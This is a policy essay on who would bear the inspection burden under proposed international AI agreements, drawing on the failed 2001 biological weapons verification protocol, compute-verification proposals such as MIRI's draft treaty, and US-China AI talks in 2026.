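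Negotiators had looked for a "smoothing function", a rule to spread visits among countries. Mahley then argued that whatever rule they chose, the "overwhelming bulk" of visits would still go to the countries least likely to be making biological weapons, because most of the biology was there. He said random visits would risk harming "innocent declared facilities", with almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty one. The protections could also do harm, because a company that covered its equipment to keep a secret might look as if it were hiding a weapon, and a rival or a hostile government could exploit the suspicion.

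He was probably right about rich democracies as a group. If the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France had all reached the cap, they would have received 35 of the 60 to 90 random visits, not counting visits to Canada, Australia and the rest of western Europe. But the burden on the United States alone would have been modest.

Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told the July hearing that even a visit to the right site would probably fail, because the staff could clean up or hide the evidence before inspectors arrived. A useful quantity of a biological weapon weighs pounds rather than tons, and the equipment fits in an ordinary building. A declaration of every site that could be misused would have to include brewers and yogurt makers.

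### The replies

Supporters of the protocol replied that the United States had helped to create the weaknesses it now complained about. Rosenberg lists several American demands that Tóth had included. American negotiators had insisted on leaving out some biodefence sites, and in 2001 they also opposed declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants. They had obtained the ban on sampling during visits and the host's control over access. They had weakened the stated purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy" of declarations to increasing confidence in their consistency.

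In her view, the protocol was also less intrusive than the chemical treaty the United States had already accepted. American drug companies regularly admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that bought their products, and those inspections went much further. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations, half of them with foreign participants or observers. All the reports concluded that the host could protect its secrets. The United States had reported no trials because, Mahley told Congress, publishing the results of a trial at one company would have given information to its competitors.

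Random visits could be defended even if they never caught anyone in the act. Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official whom Rosenberg cites, argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate commercial plant, where purchases of equipment and materials would attract no attention. Random visits would make that risky, so the government would have to move the work to a secret site and hide everything there. The undeclared site would itself be a violation if anyone found it.

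James Leonard, a former American ambassador who testified beside Mahley, recalled that UN inspectors in Iraq had found far more material for growing bacteria than the country could explain. The Iraqis claimed someone had added a zero to the order by mistake. Leonard expected the protocol to deter some governments even if it was weak, partly because they tended to overestimate what American intelligence could detect.

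This reply is partly persuasive. Forcing a secret programme out of commercial plants would make it more expensive, but a government with enough money and discipline could still run it. The UN inspectors in Iraq also had much stronger powers than the protocol's visitors would have had.

### The part that industry played

At a press conference after his statement in Geneva, Mahley said it was "incorrect" that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, and attributed the decision to an assessment by all the relevant government agencies (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). He said that the cost to the industry was one component and that companies had not opposed every kind of agreement. Two weeks earlier, he had told Congress that the government had consulted both the drug industry and the Defense Department throughout the talks.

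Rosenberg's account differs from his, but the two are compatible. She says officials encouraged companies to criticise the protocol, then used the criticism as cover for their own concerns. European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. She thinks American companies would have cooperated if their government had asked them to.

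Industry support probably mattered more in 1997 than industry opposition did in 2001. Chemical companies would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty, so they had a reason to argue for it in the Senate. Drug companies faced no such loss. The composite text only required a later conference to consider restricting exports of some equipment to non-members, and Mahley objected even to that. An AI agreement under which members sold advanced chips only to one another would give American companies a similar reason to want the United States to join.

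### Why the United States refused

The number of visits cannot have been decisive, because seven short visits a year, on the host's terms, were a small burden for a country that had accepted a cap of 20 for chemical plants. The United States could have asked for a lower number, but Mahley said no change to the text would be enough. He also told reporters he had no great difficulty with the idea of challenge inspections, which were more intrusive but would go to suspicious sites.

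Concentration mattered more because it lowered the expected benefit of inspections. A country that thinks most visits will go to innocent places has little reason to accept even a small risk to its secrets. That argument depends on trusting the countries with the most biological activity, and not everyone did. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, notes that Cuba called the American biodefence programme "a source of concern".

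The doubts about verification were sincere, but Mahley said the United States had considered the Convention unverifiable since 1991. It had still negotiated for six years, with the more modest aim of making biological work more transparent. According to Rosenberg, Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that the impact on American facilities "should be manageable" and that visits to other countries had real value. The composite text appeared six months later and included many American demands, so it is hard to see how the technical problems had become so much worse.

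The administration had changed. Rumsfeld and Cheney, who had both opposed the chemical treaty, were now defence secretary and vice president. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report a dispute over whether this change led the United States to reject the protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that President Clinton's team would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Mahley, who had served under both presidents, said he had raised the same objections throughout, but he also told Congress that the Clinton administration had left the subject to fairly junior officials, who could not settle the disputes between agencies. Clinton's team might therefore have wanted a protocol but been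 unable to get it through the Senate.

Biodefence was probably the most important specific objection. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says an additional reason for the refusal was that the United States was unwilling to open certain projects to international scrutiny. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies, for defensive research, had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, and planned to make a more potent form of anthrax. Other governments might have considered some of this work a violation.

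On this evidence, the change of administration and the wish to protect biodefence explain most of the refusal. The old doubts about verification gave the new administration a respectable argument for refusing, and the concentration of visits on trusted countries strengthened that argument.

The "innocent facilities" argument would be weaker against an AI agreement. A small building anywhere can produce a biological weapon, so the countries with the most laboratories are not necessarily the most dangerous. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and the countries with the most of it are best able to break the agreement. Most inspections would take place in the United States and China because most of the possible violations would be there. If developers learn to train such models on many small clusters, violations would be harder to locate, more like those involving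 biological weapons. The secrecy objection would be just as strong for AI, since both governments would have military work in data centres that they did not want to show.

### Biological verification in 2026

According to Whitehair and Brugger, the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, report that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. These accounts make American isolation look slightly greater than it was. China, Iran and Pakistan had resisted the text that spring, and Rosenberg thought that American silence had let them avoid criticism. China had complained in particular about clarification visits, the declaration rules and how the council would approve investigations.

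The delegates could not agree on a report of their work because they disagreed about whether to blame the United States. Negotiations on a protocol have not resumed. In December 2015, Armenia, Belarus, China and Russia proposed new talks on strengthening the Convention but left out routine visits, as the Indian defence research institute IDSA (2016) points out. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) calls verification the Convention's "elusive" layer and notes that each member has had to rely on its own resources to judge whether others comply.

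In 2022 the members set up a working group to discuss seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes a chairman's draft from August 2025 that covered possible legally binding measures. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, states that setting up the group does not affect the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so the body that failed in 2001 could in theory meet again.

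The working group missed its target, and the Convention still has no inspectors. CBW Events reports that in 2026 the group's members were still arguing about how much influence donors should have over a fund for international cooperation, and about when decisions need consensus. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the secretariat circulated a fourth revision of the draft final report, dated 19 August, at the group's ninth session that month.

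## Who would be inspected under proposed AI agreements

No AI agreement with inspectors is in force, but researchers have drafted fairly detailed rules for one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors at data centres, six include challenge inspections and three include inspections of chip factories. The proposals differ over which data centres to cover, who inspects them and for how long. Those choices would largely determine the inspection burden on the United States and China, but researchers have paid far more attention to how inspection would work than to how countries would share the burden.

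### A treaty run by the United States and China

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction if AI becomes smarter than people at every task.

Under the draft, every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover clusters at universities and medium-sized companies as well as the largest data centres. Countries would have 120 days to declare their clusters and would update the list every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so that inspectors could watch the move. If a country spread its chips over too many sites, the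 agreement's technical staff could tell it to consolidate them.

Checks at these sites would be continuous, and at first inspectors would need constant physical access. The commentary cites the precedent of American nuclear power plants, where the regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each site. Two inspectors on site every day would work 730 inspector days a year. Three data centres staffed this way would take about as many inspector days as all 200 of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2024.

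An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be present for medium-sized training runs in every member country, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and approve them in writing. A French laboratory, for example, would need both countries' approval to train a model with only a three-hundredth of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024.

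The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year for each member but sets no limit on routine inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits routine inspections to 20 a year for each country. Most of the burden under the MIRI draft would come from routine inspections, so its cap would do little for the United States.

The cap matters even less to the United States and China because the Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The cap would mainly protect other members, which would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. Once the Council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, although it could reject individual inspectors.

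Council members would pay for the regular budget, so at first the two most inspected countries would also pay for the inspectorate. The draft suggests compensating only the people and companies that own chips, not countries that host more inspectors than their neighbours. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them to a declared site.

### Designs that concentrate on technology

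*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how the United States and China could check on each other, mostly through physical access, while much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips, watch them with cameras, and limit how fast data moves between them. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but very slow ones to everything else. Slow connections are good enough for answering users' questions but not for training one model on thousands of chips. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code, which reduces the risk to secrets.

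*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, relies more on equipment. Operators would install single-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. The countries would also build a separate data centre, checked by all of them, that could run computations without revealing private data. Harack and colleagues think such a scheme could work within a few years. They assume that developers will learn to spread training over many places with little loss of efficiency, so the scheme has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

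RAND's scheme, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leaves small users alone. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and it suggests that a limit of hundreds of thousands might be practical. It has six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
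- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. A threshold of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents would exclude even Huawei's Horinger site, so most declared sites would probably be American.

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, of Uppsala University, proposed a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would constantly monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities, and other sites if the data looked odd or a member asked.

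| Proposal | Sites covered | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Member countries, chiefly the United States and China | Continuously, plus up to 20 challenge inspections per country a year |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Data centres that could join a large training run, perhaps including quite small ones | The United States and China, each checking the other | A count of the chips, then continuous camera monitoring |
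| Harack and colleagues | Small data centres as well as large ones | Member countries | Continuously, through installed hardware |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Sites with thousands of high-end chips or more | A government body or a third party | At whatever interval the parties choose |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | The most important facilities, and others if something looks wrong | A new international inspectorate | Continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop |

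### How little the proposals say about sharing the burden

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in the eight proposals they surveyed into 34 categories. The eight include every design in the table except Uppsala's. None of the categories is a country cap, an equal quota or a payment to inspected countries, and even MIRI's cap on challenge inspections has no category of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for technical measures and state that "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed", so they could have missed a remark about fairness, though a quota system would have been harder to miss. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose no cap, quota or compensation either.

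A few passages come close to the subject. The MIRI draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, with more automation and less access for foreigners. Its commentary concedes that different rules for different sites "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair". The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the treaty and repeats the warning, adding "especially if the decision making around these processes is unbalanced". RAND's scheme covers methods of checking, "not what organizations should carry them out".

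*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats concentration as an advantage, arguing that keeping chips in a few countries "reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial". Needing fewer governments makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but it also makes each one harder to replace, so a country that feels overburdened can bring down the agreement by leaving.

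The question of who would be inspected has been neglected, understandably, because the answer hardly matters if inspections can't detect cheating. Several proposed agreements would also have the United States and China inspect each other on the same terms, which seems fair without any further rule. But applying those terms to every declared site would send several times as many inspectors to the United States as to China.

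Equal terms may also affect the two countries unequally. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy research institute, published an argument that China favours AI arms control partly because American companies would obey the rules and Chinese ones would not. This objection is strongest against rules that rely on governments to police themselves. The MIRI draft partly does so by asking countries to find small clusters within their own borders. Foreign inspections would largely address the objection at declared sites, but not at sites that China had failed to declare.

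### Lower thresholds bring in more countries

Proposals differ widely on how large a cluster must be to become a declared site. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would start above 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would require licences, *A Narrow Path* at a computing speed equal to roughly 100 H100s and *Keep the Future Human* at roughly 1,000. They use estimates of the world's data centres to show how quickly the number of sites grows as the threshold falls.

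| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centres worldwide above the threshold | Can satellites find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Not reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

These counts date from 2023 and include data centres with no AI chips, so they are only a rough guide to the number of declared sites. But inspectors might also have to confirm that some undeclared data centres have no AI chips. MIRI's commentary suggests visiting every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could conceal one. These visits could take inspectors to countries with no AI industry.

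A lower size threshold for inspection reduces the American share of inspected sites but increases the number of American sites inspected. Suppose a treaty covers 100 very large sites, 70 of them American, and a lower threshold adds 1,000 smaller sites, 400 of them American. The American share falls from 70% to 43%, but the number of American sites rises from 70 to 470. American officials could say the treaty had become fairer, even though American companies would face many more inspections.

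The threshold would probably have to fall over time. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 370 after three years to catch the same models. MIRI's draft restricts research on better algorithms partly for this reason. If the restrictions failed, inspectors would have to visit more and more countries.

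The MIRI draft would also keep the list of sites short. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into a manageable number of shared facilities and use them remotely. A small country might then have only one declared site. Its government would host fewer visits, but its universities and companies would no longer keep their chips on their own premises.

Inspection would begin mainly in the United States and China and spread to other countries later, because the largest clusters would be registered first. The draft's formal deadline is 120 days for every country, but an appendix gives an expected schedule in which countries register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, and those of 100 by day 100. The smallest would take until the second year.

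### Equipment that stays all year

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use today but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Remote methods are less disruptive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as invasive, and video inspection as relatively invasive but only during setup. It classes timing a chip's replies to a trusted server as not invasive. A quick reply means that the chip must be nearby, although it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

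Checking what chips are doing takes more equipment. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft scheme by Naci Cankaya in which a rival country's computers sit permanently inside the data centre. An optical splitter copies everything that leaves the building to one of these computers, which may send home little more than a short fingerprint of each file. The rival picks a fingerprint and requests an audit thousands of times a day. Computers in a secure room on site then repeat the original calculation and report only whether the result matches and whether the treaty allows the calculation.

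If a fraction p of the data centre's outputs break the treaty, the chance that n random audits all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if 300 audits find no violation, the rival can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the outputs break the treaty. If 10,000 audits find none, that limit drops to 0.03%.

This formula does not include the size of the data centre, so Colossus 2 would need no more audits than the much smaller Horinger. Building a few huge data centres would therefore bring fewer audits than building many small ones. Counting chips, by contrast, would take inspectors far longer at Colossus 2 than at Horinger. Cankaya designed the scheme for computing that answers users' requests, however, and it is still at an early stage. Auditing a training run could be far more disruptive, because the operator might have to stop the run and use the whole data centre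 to repeat work from the last saved point.

Permanent equipment makes a country cap much less useful, because the cap limits visits and a sensor that runs all year counts as one installation or not at all. The countries would need separate limits on what the equipment may record and send. The cost would also depend on the number of chips rather than the number of sites, so American companies would pay most of it. Under RAND's scheme, owners may have to replace chips whose built-in security is too weak. According to MIRI's commentary, secure monitoring features in new chips will probably take another two to five years to develop. Resident inspectors would probably have to stay until then.

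### A neutral site

Harack and colleagues also consider putting the data centre that all sides have checked in a neutral location. Operators could send it a sample of their declared work, and it could repeat the calculations to check their declarations. This would move some of the checking out of the United States and China, but inspectors would still have to visit the original sites to count chips and confirm that the records came from the right machines.

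To repeat a calculation, a neutral site may need the model's weights, which laboratories are very reluctant to send to another country. In Cankaya's scheme the weights never leave the building, so a company that worries more about leaks than about visitors might prefer to have the rival's equipment on its own premises. The host of a neutral site would gain some influence over the agreement, but it would also have to protect an obvious target for spies.

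MIRI's commentary mentions a more drastic option, not adopted in its draft, in which countries would move their most important AI infrastructure to third countries. Those countries could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. Far fewer inspections would then take place in the United States and China. But both countries would have to put some of their most valuable computers under another government's control, and the United States would have the most to move.

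### Inspecting chip factories

A few companies outside the United States and China make the most important parts of an AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the advanced processors. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI estimates in its commentary that most AI chips come from a type of TSMC production line found in only two or three plants, so monitoring them would not need many inspectors.

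The MIRI draft would require every new chip to be tracked from the factory to a declared site, and production to halt wherever tracking was impossible. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the Council's consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block an ASML export to a third country. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. For the Netherlands and South Korea, losing control over sales and production would probably matter more than the inspections.

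Taiwan presents a harder problem, since China does not recognise it as a state. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips. TSMC's manufacturing secrets are much more valuable to China than a nuclear power station, so Taiwan would have good reason to insist on inspectors from outside China.

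Factory checks would only partly reduce the inspection burden on the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to look for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Challenge inspections could then become rarer after the first year or two. This would especially help China, because more of its computing is hidden from outsiders. Inspectors would still have to check how declared chips were being used and monitor China's own chip factories.

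The initial search could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of these chips, but perhaps a million would remain untraced.

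### National inspectors or an international agency

The United States and China could inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did, or leave the work to an international agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. They see this as a strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate. The precedent is weaker than that, because multilateral treaties did not use institutional inspectors slightly more than half the time. An AI agreement with 150 members but only two heavily inspected countries might also work much like a bilateral one.

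The practical arguments for a neutral agency are better. A hundred countries could not arrange to inspect each other as easily as two can, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral agency's findings as politics. The agency could also order an inspection automatically when its data showed something unusual, so no country would have to accuse another. This would close the gap in the MIRI draft that lets the United States and China veto inspections of themselves.

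Automatic inspections would affect countries unequally, however. If each site produced one false alarm every five years, a country with 70 declared sites would receive 14 unnecessary visits a year, while a country with ten would receive two. A country that published more about its power grid and cloud services might also set off more alarms.

An AI inspection agency would struggle to find staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Stationing two resident inspectors at each of 100 data centres would require 200, plus more to cover holidays and night shifts.

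An agency would also need legal powers that no existing body has. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how 24 of the IAEA's tools might apply to AI. It gives a low rating to confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre, because no central body can require companies to provide them. The MIRI draft makes governments responsible for the lists instead, but other countries would then have to trust those governments or check for themselves.

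China has experience with international inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the IAEA already works there alongside two Chinese nuclear agencies, but only at facilities China has chosen to offer.

A purely bilateral agreement would place the smallest burden on third countries. They would receive no inspectors, except perhaps at American or Chinese data centres on their soil, and would pay nothing. But they would have no vote and might learn little about the inspections. If the United States and China announced that both were complying, a government in Brazil or Germany could not easily check.

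Under the MIRI draft, other members would have to admit American and Chinese inspectors without getting an equal right in return. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China, but it would have no such duty to anyone else. In exchange, these other members could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision, and they would not pay for the regular budget unless they joined the Council.

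An international agency would give smaller countries more influence. They could vote on its rules, read its reports and supply some of its inspectors. They would probably have to pay dues, as they do at the IAEA, and accept some routine inspections themselves.

Staying outside an agreement might be worse for a country than being inspected under it. Under the MIRI draft, members would, by default, not sell AI chips to non-members. The draft would also permit sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres being used to develop superintelligence. A country with only a single university cluster might well choose to accept a few inspectors instead.

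## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept inspection

By December 2026 the United States and China had begun official talks about AI, but they had not agreed to any limit that inspectors could check. Each has strong reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres, and most of those reasons apply as much to a single visit as to many. An American president would also need Congress's help to make companies admit inspectors.

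### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) noted in June that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the American government had issued no matching statement.

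US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

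Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, with AI seventh of the eight. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which is almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither passage mentions inspection, verification or limits on computing power. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

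The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement, reporting only that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Data centre inspections would do little to verify it, because they can't show whether an officer approved an attack.

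Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

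These talks may not last. The two governments held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society blames its staffing, since diplomats and White House officials ran it without an agency that understood frontier models and had authority over them. Asia Society expects the new dialogue to take at least a year or two and to produce technical exchanges and a few narrow confidence-building measures rather than an arms control treaty.

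Neither country has an obvious agency to send or receive AI inspectors, as national authorities such as India's do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American government's main body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and can't stop a release. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. In China, several ministries, the security services and the army could each claim responsibility for AI inspection, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

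### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A government might refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to inspection, but the United States and China, which have most of the chips, did not make even these light commitments.

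On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Beijing's stated position is closer to his than Washington's is. When a reporter asked Guo in September whether the dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he said China wanted the UN to be the main channel but was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Supporting the UN commits China to little until somebody proposes actual inspectors.

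### American objections

The Trump administration's first concern is the American lead. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same report, Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would not require anyone to slow down. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If he is right, a limit on American training would make the United States less safe even if China obeyed it too. Better inspection would not answer that objection, because the objection is to the limit itself.

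Another objection is that an agreement would bind only the country that kept it. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington research institute R Street, recommends talking to China but signing nothing. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. When Japan left and began building freely, the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around the limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street thinks AI would be even harder to check, because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain".

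Neither of those treaties had inspectors, so they are better evidence against unverified promises than against inspection. Chips are also a rough equivalent of tonnage, since inspectors can count them. R Street's stronger argument is that better algorithms make a fixed number of chips more dangerous over time, whereas a battleship of a given size stayed roughly as dangerous from year to year.

American officials also worry about theft. Asia Society mentions Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, long-standing theft of company secrets, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared hostile users would get around the model's safeguards. Officials who worried about foreigners using a model would surely worry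 more about letting foreign engineers near the machines that stored its weights.

The government's rules are also becoming more secret. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give security agencies up to 30 days with a powerful new model before release. The test for which models qualify is classified, because publishing it might reveal what American cyber agencies can do. An agreement with China could not rely on a threshold that China was not allowed to know. Negotiators could base the threshold on computing power instead, but they would then not be directly regulating the abilities that worry the security agencies.

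Military work makes access even harder. The Pentagon rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it signed agreements with several leading AI developers. Much of the most secret work runs in separate facilities, which an agreement could handle under special rules. Training is harder to separate. A company may train one model in a commercial data centre and later supply versions of it to both office workers and the armed forces, so its largest civilian site also serves the military. If every such site could claim a national security exclusion, inspectors might have little left to inspect.

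### Chinese objections

Chinese officials usually discuss AI governance in terms of principles, so their likely objections to inspection must partly be inferred. The clearest statement of those principles is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Since the September summit, both governments have also said they want a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomacy, respect generally includes respect for sovereignty, which would rule out inspectors who arrive without China's consent but not those it had agreed to admit. China already admits chemical inspectors, and in some years it hosts dozens of inspections.

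The fear of spying is older. While negotiators were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, China opposed letting one country's intelligence reports trigger an inspection of another. It wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 votes, but settled for 30. It would probably want a similar limit on challenge inspections of data centres. China has also broadened its counter-espionage law since then. A 2023 revision covers documents and data that bear on national security even if they are not state secrets, and a data centre's list of customers and workloads could easily fall into that category. China would need to exempt inspectors from the law, or at least promise not to use it against them.

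Export controls give China a complaint about fairness before anyone has designed an inspection. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. American companies face no such limit. If an agreement added inspectors to these controls, Beijing would see itself as opening its data centres to the country trying to keep them small. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and thought Washington had sought the September talks for fear that China was gaining the advantage.

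The naval treaty that R Street cites as a warning to Americans could equally serve as a warning about this kind of inequality. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan left after the other powers refused to give it parity. Japan might have left anyway, since its army had already occupied Manchuria and its government wanted freedom to act in Asia. But an AI agreement that froze computing power at today's levels would give China a much worse ratio than Japan had.

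In an obvious bargain, China would admit inspectors and the United States would sell it more chips, which the inspectors could then track. The two sides did not explore this in the September talks, which left out export controls. Washington would have to accept losing some of its lead, and China might not want the chips very much. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he called "probably many years behind".

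Inspectors would find out how many working chips China has. If it has fewer than outsiders believe, an accurate count would weaken its position in other negotiations with Washington. If it has more, the count would show that export controls had failed and give American officials a reason to tighten them. Either way, China has a reason to prefer uncertainty. The United States would not face the same problem, since its capacity is already largely visible.

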